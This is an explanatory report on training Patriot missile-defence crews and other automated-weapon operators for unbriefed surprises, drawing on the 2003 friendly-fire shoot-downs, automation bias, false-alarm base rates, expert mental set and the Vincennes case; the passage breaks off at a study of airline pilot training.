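# Training operators of automated weapons for confusing situations and unbriefed surprises

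## Where did the call for unbriefed surprises come from?

Some weapons detect, sort and attack targets largely by computer, while their crews mostly monitor the computer. The American Patriot air-defence system, which shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, was among the first of these weapons that the United States used in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. Both were cases of friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, which official US documents call fratricide. A panel of advisers to the US Secretary of Defense studied the losses and called for, among other things, a different kind of training in which Patriot crews would practise on scenarios containing surprises that nobody had briefed them about.

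Acting on this request means working out what counts as a surprise, whether practice on one surprise helps with the next, and how much any training can help a person who may have less than a minute to overrule a machine. Researchers have studied these questions mostly with pilots, naval teams and volunteers at simulators, and much less with missile crews. The problem has continued beyond Patriot and Iraq. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own F/A-18s, and a command investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the error (Seck, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

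### How a crew supervises Patriot

Under supervisory control, a person sets, watches and corrects a computer that runs a process. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, contrast this with older air-defence systems, whose crews carried out engagements themselves. The operator of an automated weapon is the person at its console who supervises its decisions.

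A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers, missiles and a control station in a shelter on the back of a truck. The control station is the only crewed part, typically with three operators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System*. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) describe their roles in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. The tactical control officer, a lieutenant or warrant officer, normally makes the firing decisions, talks to higher posts and is responsible for protecting friendly aircraft in the sector. The tactical control assistant, officially a sergeant, brings the launchers up from standby and presses the "engage" switch. A communications operator, who is technically not an air defender, handles reports and keeps the log. When the researchers visited units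 in the mid-2010s, they often found more junior people in these roles than the official table specifies, including one private who routinely worked as the assistant.

A tactical director oversees several batteries from a battalion post called the Information and Coordination Central. Each battery depends on its link to this post for much of its information about the wider airspace. White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats* quotes a tactical control officer who relied on higher posts to keep her crew from engaging friendly aircraft or false tracks. She said there could be as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

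A track is an object that the radar follows. Patriot's computer classifies each track (as an aircraft, a ballistic missile and so on) and identifies it as friend or enemy, partly using "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment. The battery sends out a coded radio signal, and a device on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the device may have failed.

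*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode the computer prepares the engagement, but a person must authorise the launch. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can still abort a missile in flight. The launchers have a separate setting, standby or ready. A launcher on standby cannot fire in either mode, which mattered a great deal in April 2003.

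Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American anti-missile system built to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among clutter and ambiguous objects, and Hawley considers the borrowed logic too "brittle" for that setting because it handles unusual cases badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement. The Army thought highly of the result.

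Situation awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An operator who has watched a quiet screen for hours may have little of it when a symbol appears. Operators may also show automation bias, which means accepting the system's recommendation without checking it against other information. US policy requires "positive human control" over weapons like Patriot. Hawley and his co-authors took this to mean that a decision to shoot or hold fire rests on conscious problem solving. By 2017 Hawley had concluded that nobody had ever clearly defined the requirement, and that developers and commanders considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

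### The Tornado

The most detailed public account of the first shoot-down is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of the second, ZG710, did not know that its IFF equipment had a fault. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before engine start and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The RAF board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that might give no warning in the cockpit.

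As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight profile matched the criteria Patriot's computer used to recognise an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

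The Patriot crew on the ground were looking out for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They interrogated the track and got no reply. They had about one minute to act. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

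The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and they could reach their battalion only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps because of their poor connection to the battalion. The RAF board judged that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

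The crew broke none of the rules in force that night. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within procedure, and its investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A drill is repeated practice of a fixed procedure in response to a known cue. The crew saw a known cue, the missile symbol with no IFF reply, and gave the response that went with it. The case is awkward for anyone who designs training because better execution of the drill would have produced the same launch, possibly sooner.

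### The F/A-18

Commanders reacted to the loss of the Tornado by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode without firing, and someone would check again before a missile launched. The second shoot-down happened while this arrangement was in place.

On 2 April a Navy F/A-18C flown by Lieutenant Nathan White was on a bombing run near Karbala, south of Baghdad, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. In Hawley's account, Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting kept them from firing. The order removed that setting,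 and the first available launcher fired. Its missile used its own seeker to steer in the last stage. The seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's aircraft.

Hawley leaves open whether the tactical director did not know what his order would do or forgot in the rush. A director who did not know needs to be taught how the modes and the launcher settings interact, while one who forgot needs practice at recalling this under pressure.

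Other accounts of what the radar detected differ somewhat from this one. Ten years earlier, Hawley (2007) had written in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users) that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Central Command's public findings, released after more than 20 months, are closer to that version. They blamed operators at two Patriot batteries, as Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that both batteries mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers broke standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain why the operators made the mistake.

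Hawley's 2017 account is more specific, and he had read the inquiry's papers, but the question stays open without the full report. Both kinds of error do seem to have occurred in that war. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, describing operators who saw incoming ballistic missiles that in some cases did not exist and in others were American aircraft. Operators need a different check for each error. Checking speed, height or origin might reveal that a real object has the wrong label, while the useful check for an object that does not exist is whether any other radar shows it.

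An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, saying he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and that both crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

### What the investigators found

The Army board of inquiry examined the individual shoot-downs. From August 2003 to June 2004, a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), the Secretary of Defense's advisory panel, studied how Patriot had performed in the war as a whole. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage.

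The Science Board named three shortfalls related to friendly fire, and crew training was only part of the third. The first was identification equipment. Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war, and the task force said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second was the links between systems. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's airborne radar planes were supposed to share tracks and build a common picture from them. The Board thought this was still a long way off, and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The third was how the Army had set up Patriot and trained people to use it. Its operation was largely automatic, "and the operators were trained to trust the system's software". This approach suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for a sky in which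 nearly everything was friendly.

The RAF board's list for the Tornado is longer, with eight contributory factors. Firing doctrine and crew training together make up one. The others include the broad classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, the missing codes, the aircraft's faulty IFF, the route it had to fly and misleading instructions to aircrew. The board concluded without qualification that a working reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. It said only that the computer would "probably" have corrected itself if the crew had held its fire. On this evidence, repairing the transponder would have been a surer way to save the Tornado than training the operators better.

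Still, training drew severe criticism, most sharply from the Army's own side. The board of inquiry faulted Patriot training for using "rote drills" where it should have exercised "high-level judgment", and called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and colleagues explain that the Army taught the air battle the same way it taught packing up a battery and setting it down again. Drills suit that job because its steps are fixed. In an air battle, each action depends on what the operator makes of the situation, so a trainee could pass every separate task and remain "clueless" about the fight as a whole. The training was also short, and Hawley and colleagues estimated that an officer new to Patriot could qualify as a tactical control officer after about eight months, as few as four of them on the job.

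The RAF board found that crews had learned in training to "react quickly, engage early" and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but had little practice with threats specific to Iraq or with telling false alarms from real ones.

The finding that crews had learned to trust the machine too readily is about as well established as anything in the affair. Three official bodies in two countries made much the same criticism, and two of them belonged to the side that had fired. The evidence does have limits. The Army board's reports are classified, and its verdict on training is public mainly because it was quoted by Hawley, who was not neutral, having warned the Army against automatic mode since 1992. The inquiries were also not fully independent, since the British and American investigators shared information, and the Army and the Air Force briefed the Science Board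 on their investigations. It is less certain how far the crews' trust in the machine caused either shoot-down, and the Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to pin down exact causes.

According to Hawley, operational tests before the 2003 war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later versions, and operator training never covered it, so users went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. So the Army's testers already had reason to expect what happened in the Tornado incident. Briefing operators on known faults would have closed part of the training gap without any new kind of scenario. Hawley therefore warned against blaming the operators too much, and traced the trouble to choices that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

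### The recommendation and the warning attached to it

The Science Board's full report is classified. The public summary of January 2005 does not contain the phrase "unbriefed surprises" and mentions training only once, in a sentence on the changes that greater operator control would require ("software, displays, and training"). The phrase is known because Hawley and colleagues printed two extracts from the full report in 2006, noting that these passages were not classified. Hawley printed the same extracts again in 2007.

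The first extract calls for Patriot to move from a fully automated philosophy towards a "man-in-the-loop" one, in which operators understand and control the engagement. The second calls for better training and simulations to support that change, including "the ability to train on confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

Read together, the extracts present the training as the second half of a package. The Board wanted to hand decisions back to people, who would then need practice in making them. Scenarios full of surprises would do less for a crew whose weapon still fired by default. The extract leaves trainers to decide what counts as a surprise, how many a crew should meet, and how to test whether the practice has worked. Taken literally, an unbriefed surprise is an event in a training scenario that the crew has not been told to expect and cannot infer from the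 exercise plan.

Hawley and colleagues warned that programming the two shoot-downs into the simulator would not be enough. They argued that the events of 2003 were examples of a class of possible anomalies, and that later battlefields would produce others, some similar and some not. An anomaly class is a family of failures with a common cause, such as false tracks from radar interference.

Hawley and colleagues drew on Jens Rasmussen, an earlier writer on human error in automated plants, who observed that an abnormal event becomes routine once it enters a training programme. Trainers come to treat it as one isolated fault, found and dealt with. For example, instructors might copy the false track of 2 April into an exercise, so that a lone ballistic missile appears while the launchers are on standby. This would surprise the first crew to meet it, but by the tenth run the crew would have learned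 to hold fire whenever a lone track appears. That drill would help them little against a real aircraft labelled as a missile. Rasmussen had two further reasons for doubting that practice can cover extreme situations. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system will behave when it happens.

The authors therefore wanted training to do more than supply a stock of odd cases. They distinguished routine expertise, which is fast and accurate performance on familiar cases, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise that a case is unfamiliar and work out a suitable response. They held that adaptive expertise rests on routine expertise, so drills are still needed. A surprise scenario is worth running only if it helps trainees handle other surprises. This depends on transfer, the effect of training on tasks or events that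 the trainee has not practised. They thought much of that help has to come from the after-action review, the structured discussion after an exercise of what happened and why, because trainees need to learn why a decision was good or bad as well as how it turned out.

Hawley and colleagues drew all this from the research literature and from watching Patriot units train. They had run no experiment on it, and they listed both training for unreliable automation and training for adaptability among the problems that still needed research. They also wrote that operators must avoid both "blind faith and wholesale mistrust". A crew that had learned to doubt every symbol on the screen might well have spared the Tornado, but it might also have let through one of the nine real ballistic missiles.

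## What does an operator supervising an automated weapon have to judge?

### How much an alarm is worth

When Patriot labels a track as an incoming missile, the operator has to judge how likely the label is to be right. That depends on how often the system makes mistakes and how many friendly aircraft are in the sky. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days of war, compared with some 41,000 coalition sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Suppose the system detects all nine missiles and wrongly labels one sortie in 10,000 as a missile (the error rates here are hypothetical). Patriot would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so about 4 of every 13 alarms would be false. At an error rate of one in 1,000, about 41 of every 50 alarms would be false. An alarm would be as likely to be false as real at an error rate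 of about one in 4,600.

The machine with the higher error rate still labels 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties correctly, but fewer than one in five of its alarms are real. An operator who knew only the first figure would be badly misled about how far to trust an alarm.

The example probably understates how many false alarms the machine would produce, because it counts each sortie only once. The Science Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot fire units were watching the same sky, so there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would still produce about two false alarms. The example also leaves out false tracks that come from no aircraft at all, like the one Hawley described in the loss of the F/A-18.

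The same system would produce a different share of false alarms in a different war. If an enemy fired 100 missiles while friendly aircraft flew only 1,000 sorties, an error rate of one in 1,000 would give one false alarm among 101 alarms. An operator who learned to trust the system in that war would trust it too much in Iraq in 2003.

A second source of information can help a great deal if it works. If 95 per cent of friendly aircraft answer an IFF interrogation, only two of the 41 false alarms in the earlier example would go unanswered, along with nine real ones. If a quarter of friendly aircraft failed to answer, about ten false alarms would remain, and an unanswered alarm would again be more likely false than real. The operator therefore needs to know how well IFF is working at the time. The check is useless against a false track with no aircraft behind it, because nothing is there to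 reply.

Operators could hardly learn these odds on the job. If each of the month's 13 alarms appeared at only one of the 60 fire units, most crews would see none. Operators have to judge whether each alarm is for a missile or a friendly aircraft, because firing at all 13 could destroy four friendly aircraft, and holding fire every time would let nine missiles through.

### What Patriot soldiers found hardest

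In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, a study sponsored by the US Army Research Institute, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked Patriot soldiers what goes wrong in supervising an automated weapon. They defined supervisory control in air defence as five abilities: understanding how the mission, the system's settings and the crew's roles relate; setting the system up to suit the mission; reading its data correctly; responding appropriately; and adapting when conditions change or are new. Scenarios with unbriefed surprises are meant to exercise the ability to adapt.

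The researchers interviewed 29 soldiers. Fifteen were operators from batteries and battalion posts, with an average of 2.9 years' experience on Patriot. Eight were trainers, averaging 13 years, and four were evaluators, averaging about ten. The other two, also trainers, described how an air battle unfolds. Each soldier sorted eight cards, which named problems from the research literature, by how much each problem could harm the mission, with a score of 8 for the most harmful. The researchers excluded data from three participants.

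| Problem | Meaning | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | Not knowing the system's limits, or how settings and operator actions affect it | 8 | 6.9 |
| Inability to combine critical information | Failing to find, understand and use what situation awareness requires | 6 | 5.6 |
| Insufficient understanding of one's own role | Not seeing how the operator's job, the system's behaviour and the battle relate | 6 | 5.1 |
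| Attentional tunnelling | Fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest | 5 | 4.8 |
| Insufficient mode awareness | Losing track of what the system is doing and will do next | 4 | 4.3 |
| Track identification | Trouble identifying a track when the information conflicts | 4 | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | Accepting the system's recommendation without critical thought | 2 | 3.0 |
| Double-hatting | One person managing system settings and fire control at once | 2 | 2.8 |

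Understanding the system ranked clearly first. Soldiers said they had learned much of this on their own, often on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. An operator might, for example, know which settings to change after a particular message but not how the change affects the system's performance. When the researchers asked which one skill would help most, system knowledge again ranked first, with eight of 31 answers, followed by critical or adaptive thinking with seven.

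Automation bias surprisingly ranked second from bottom, even though the inquiries into the 2003 shoot-downs had stressed it. Most soldiers said the Army had warned them throughout their training about blind trust in firing decisions, so they would not simply go along with the machine. They may have been right, but the ranking recorded only what they believed and included no test of what they did at the console. An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation without checking it has little reason to notice the mistake.

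Another explanation fits the rest of the ranking better. Drzymala and colleagues concluded from the interviews that automation bias can result from missing knowledge. An operator who does not know that a maintenance fault is distorting the picture has no reason to question it. If so, the soldiers ranked the cause, missing knowledge, at the top of the list and one of its effects, automation bias, near the bottom. The Tornado shootdown fits this explanation. The crew that fired had made one check, an IFF interrogation, and the lack of a reply was consistent with the label. They needed to know that the criteria behind the label were broad enough to include a descending aircraft, but their training had not covered this.

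The low ranking is still not reassuring. Mode awareness, track identification and automation bias all figured in accounts of 2003, yet all three ranked in the lower half of the list. Some soldiers discounted mode awareness because they said training had dealt with it. Most thought identification was manageable as long as crews followed procedure, and those who ranked it low pointed out that several people share the task. But the soldiers also said identification becomes harder when a crew loses its primary communications, which was roughly the situation of the crew that shot down the Tornado.

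The study supports only modest conclusions. The warrant officers who specialise in air-defence tactics worried more about automation bias than others did, but this is only a hint because the groups were too small for meaningful statistical comparison. Opinions on automation bias also varied more than on any other problem, with scores from 1 to 8. A soldier who ranked a problem low thought it less harmful than the others, but did not necessarily think it harmless. The researchers chose the cards, and none covered the difficulty of staying alert through a long, empty shift.

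Vigilance does appear among the six key skills that the researchers drew from the literature and checked against the interviews:

- System operation, which means setting up and adjusting the system and knowing what each change will do.
- Situation awareness, including awareness of what other posts know that the crew does not.
- Interpretation, such as working out whether a track's movement fits its label.
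- Decision-making, about firing and about much else, such as which task to drop when there are too many.
- Vigilance, or watching for changes over long periods. Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch, and they seldom practise this at home.
- Crew resource management, a term from aviation for making good use of all the people, information and equipment available to a crew.

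Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training. They wanted instructors to teach why the system behaves as it does, as well as how to work it. Soldiers should also learn to trace the "third and fourth order effects" of an action, partly by talking through scenarios away from the equipment. Early in their training, operators should form a mental model of how the system, the crew and the chain of command fit together. Crew training should specify which data and messages contribute to situation awareness and where they come from. Crews should learn the principles of crew resource management before exercises begin, since many now learn to work together by trial and error. Operators should learn one another's jobs before they deploy. Evaluators should have standard measures of supervisory skills to use alongside results such as whether the crew destroyed the missile.

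The researchers did not test any of these changes, but the case for separate measures is still strong, as the first version of the alarm example shows. A crew that fired at all 13 alarms without thinking would be right nine times and destroy every enemy missile. An evaluator who looked mainly at missiles destroyed might rate that crew highly.

### When to trust the machine

No course can teach an operator everything about Patriot's software. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides this reliance when complexity or unforeseen situations make a complete understanding impractical. Trainers then have to decide what operators need to know for that trust to be well founded. Hawley and colleagues took three subjects from the review: how reliable the operator should expect the automation to be, what mechanisms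 could make it fail, and how the conditions of use affect its reliability.

Expected reliability is easy to teach badly. Hawley and colleagues cite a warning by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder that automation less than 75 per cent reliable is worse than none. The machine with an error rate of one in 1,000 is right about 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties and about 18 per cent of its alarms, so it passes this test on the first figure and fails on the second. An operator who has to act on alarms needs the second figure, for each kind of alarm and for the traffic expected that day.

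An operator who understands how a weapon works can anticipate confusing situations that nobody has listed. For example, an operator who knows that Patriot's computer recognises anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile can ask which friendly manoeuvres might match that profile. An operator told only that false alarms sometimes occur would not know when to suspect one.

The operator can tell from the conditions when a known weakness is likely to matter, such as when a return route brings aircraft down towards the battery or the link to the battalion is broken.

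Together, the three subjects support what Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, among others, call situation-specific trust. Hawley and colleagues describe this as trust that varies with context, so that the operator relies on the automation where it works well and treats its advice as suspect in cases that training has taught them to look for. For example, an operator might accept a ballistic missile label during an expected attack when a second radar shows the same object, but recheck an anti-radiation missile label on an object descending along the route to a friendly air base. The operator can do most of the thinking behind both judgements before the shift begins, which matters when an alarm leaves a minute or less to decide.

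Engineers should fix any failure they understand well enough to teach, but fixes can take years, so operators still need to learn about these failures. Army testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft before the war. The computer may also lack facts that the crew has, such as a change to the day's return route.

Hawley and colleagues had doubts about how far this would work. Developers must push the system to its limits in tests and be "brutally honest" with users about the results. Even then, the researchers thought it unclear whether well-prepared operators could make the decisions that situation-specific trust requires, and they called for much more research. The approach also covers only weaknesses that somebody has already found.

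### Why a list of steps misses the job

Before trainers can teach any of this, someone has to identify it as part of the job. The Army usually does so by task analysis. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014), a report for the Army Research Institute, describes the method. Analysts divide a mission into jobs, the jobs into tasks, and the tasks into subtasks and steps. Trainers then turn the tasks into learning objectives. This has advantages, because a task usually has a clear beginning and end and an instructor can easily check whether a trainee has done it.

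Like drills, task analysis suits work with a fixed order of steps. In an air battle, several different sequences may lead to the same good result, which Hawley and colleagues call equifinality. Faced with a doubtful track, one operator might call the battalion first, another might watch for a change of course, and a third might compare the track with the return routes. All three might be right, but an instructor using a timed, fixed-order checklist would have to fail two of them.

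Breaking the mission down also removes each task from its setting. Cobb and colleagues found that the usual analysis could identify tasks that crew members must coordinate, but did not examine how they coordinate them. Situation awareness and the training for it tended to remain ill-defined. They add that the method works well for decisions that follow rules, such as choosing from a set of options or accepting or rejecting a single one, but poorly when people must weigh up a situation or devise a response. This may help to explain why the Army taught firing decisions as drills, since the operator's formal task is only to accept or reject the system's recommendation. But to do that well, the operator must first judge what the track is, which is the kind of decision the method handles poorly.

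Better task analysis by the Army would have closed part of the gap. Cobb and colleagues report an earlier review by Brooks and others, which found that analysts had concentrated on the tasks of operating Patriot and neglected those of supervising it. The Army had also failed to re-examine training needs after major upgrades.

Cobb and colleagues considered two ways to close more of the gap. The first would replace tasks with mission events as the basic unit. The second would keep the Army's procedure and add two analyses. They preferred the second because training staff would find the results familiar and easier to use. The Army's Air Defense School approved this version for trial in 2014.

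The first addition is to study the crew as a whole. Analysts ask experienced crews what each member does in each phase of a mission, who coordinates the others, who steps in when something goes wrong, and how the crew detects and corrects errors. They use the answers to work out who depends on whom for information, both inside the shelter and up the chain of command.

The second addition identifies what experts do when no procedure covers the situation. Analysts search past evaluations for tasks on which soldiers scored below average. They also ask experts to describe unpredictable events from their own operations, including how they first noticed each event, how they resolved it, and what knowledge or skill they needed. The analysts then sort the events into categories, identify how the experts responded, turn those responses into training tasks and have experts check the result. This is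 probably the most useful part of the method for someone writing surprise scenarios, because it yields real events, grouped by type, with the cues that alerted the experts.

Drzymala, Buehner and colleagues (2015), in *Alternative Front End Analysis for Automated Complex Systems*, tried the method on the training for an existing air-defence system and on a networked system still in development. They concluded that it identified training requirements the standard analysis had missed. But the team that designed the method also judged its success, and a longer list of requirements does not prove that crews trained on it will perform better.

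The method also depends on what experts can report. Cobb and colleagues caution that experts may overestimate their own understanding, skip details that a novice would notice, and misjudge what other people find difficult. Their interviews can reveal only surprises that somebody has met and recognised, so they would not uncover a false track that a crew took for a real missile and nobody questioned afterwards.

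## Why does rehearsing expected cases leave operators unprepared?

A crew can rehearse only the events that somebody has thought to put into an exercise. Experiments going back to the 1940s show that practising for some events can make people worse at handling others. People who have practised one kind of problem sometimes fail at a new one that almost anybody can solve without practice.

### A familiar answer can hide a better one

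In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out water using imaginary jugs. In one of his problems, described in Bilalić and McLeod's *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2014), the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is exactly 100. The solver fills the 127-unit jug, then uses it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice, which leaves 100 units (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems that could be solved the same way, Luchins asked for 20 units from jugs holding 23, 49 and 3. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is quicker to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3.

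*Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that over 80 per cent of the volunteers missed the shorter method. Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve. With jugs of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, for instance, the practised steps leave 42, while 28 − 3 gives 25. Of the volunteers who had practised, 64 per cent failed, compared with only 5 per cent of a group that had skipped the practice problems. Psychologists call this mental set, or the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps people from finding a better one.

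Five water-jug problems are too few to make anyone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues tested for the same effect in chess players. They showed strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a well-known five-move sequence called "smothered mate". The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win and gave them unlimited time. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version. Another experiment used more ordinary positions, asked for "the best move" and allowed five minutes for each. The table shows how often players found the better solution.

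| Players | Familiar solution available? | Shortest mate | Best move (four positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | Yes | 100% | 92% (with international masters) |
| International masters | Yes | 50% | 92% (with grandmasters) |
| Masters | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C (average players) | No | 0% | 47% |

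Every chess expert who missed the better solution found it once the familiar one no longer worked, so they did not lack the knowledge. When the familiar solution was available, they performed like players about three standard deviations weaker, who would normally have no chance against them. Twelve other experts studied the first position with both solutions shown and predicted, too optimistically, that 74 per cent of masters would find the shorter one. An instructor who writes an exercise also knows the answer, and could easily underestimate its difficulty in the same way.

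The players who failed had looked for a shorter win for about as long as those who succeeded, typically eight or nine seconds. Bilalić and McLeod describe a later experiment in which eye tracking showed that five experts kept looking at the squares that mattered for smothered mate, even while they believed they were looking for something else. Similarly, an operator who has taken a symbol for an incoming missile might sincerely try to check it, but only look again at the speed and heading that first suggested a missile.

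The effect has a limit. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* that all of the experts and most of the novices avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. This is less reassuring for weapons crews, because a chess player can see on the board why a move is bad, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had little on their screen to show that firing was a mistake.

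Chess differs from air defence in too many ways for the size of the effect to apply there. But mental set also seems to occur in more practical work. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study by Lewandowsky and Kirsner in which expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context the researchers presented it in.

### What the crew of the Vincennes expected to see

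Expectations may also affect what people believe the facts are, before they start looking for an answer. The standard example is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The airliner was on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died, according to *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655*.

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The aircraft was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was moving at fighter speed and descending, perhaps to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The same newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat.

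Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the military investigation, thought the crew's errors might owe a great deal to stress, to fixing on one task and to an "unconscious distortion of data". In this explanation, called "scenario fulfilment", people decide what is happening and then unconsciously distort new data to fit.

The crew had good reason to have an attack in mind. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the background in a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual assault around the 4 July holiday. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and another American ship had warned off an F-14 the day before. The airliner left 27 minutes behind any scheduled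 departure and did not answer radio warnings.

Then a crew member read an IFF reply in a military mode that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the identification. About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, and three others supported his report.

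The errors about identity, speed and height all pointed towards an attack, as one would expect if the crew were fitting data to a story. But there were only a few errors, and some have more ordinary explanations. The crew member at the IFF equipment had set it to the range of the airfield and needed to move that setting by hand as the airliner flew on, so he may have picked up a reply from another aircraft. Crowe recommended studying a way for the ship's large display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A crew member following altitude figures during a gunfight could have misread them without any bias, and the three who agreed may have been relying on his report. The investigators never found a satisfactory explanation.

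Crowe objected more radically that the errors probably had not mattered. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. An aircraft above 13,000 feet could still have attacked from nine miles away. If Crowe was right, an unbiased crew would probably have fired too.

His argument is weaker than it first appears because he considered the errors one at a time. A captain who heard that the aircraft was slow, climbing and giving no military reply would have had three reasons for doubt at once. *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, an account on the Iran Chamber Society's website, reports that the crew of another ship, USS Sides, identified the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired. If this is accurate, a crew could reach the right conclusion from the data, at least when it was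 not firing at gunboats.

Scenario fulfilment therefore plausibly explains the crew's mistakes, but it is less certain that it explains the deaths. The case is also only indirect evidence about training, because intelligence reports and recent encounters are enough to explain what the crew expected. Still, exercises could easily create the same expectation. If every unidentified aircraft that approaches in training turns out to be hostile, a crew learns to assume that any such aircraft is a threat.

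### Emergencies that pilots knew were coming

Predictable exercises can mislead trainers as well as crews, because a good score may show only that the crew remembers the exercise. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, examined this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). Pilots in several recent fatal crashes had failed to apply skills learned in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release on the study.

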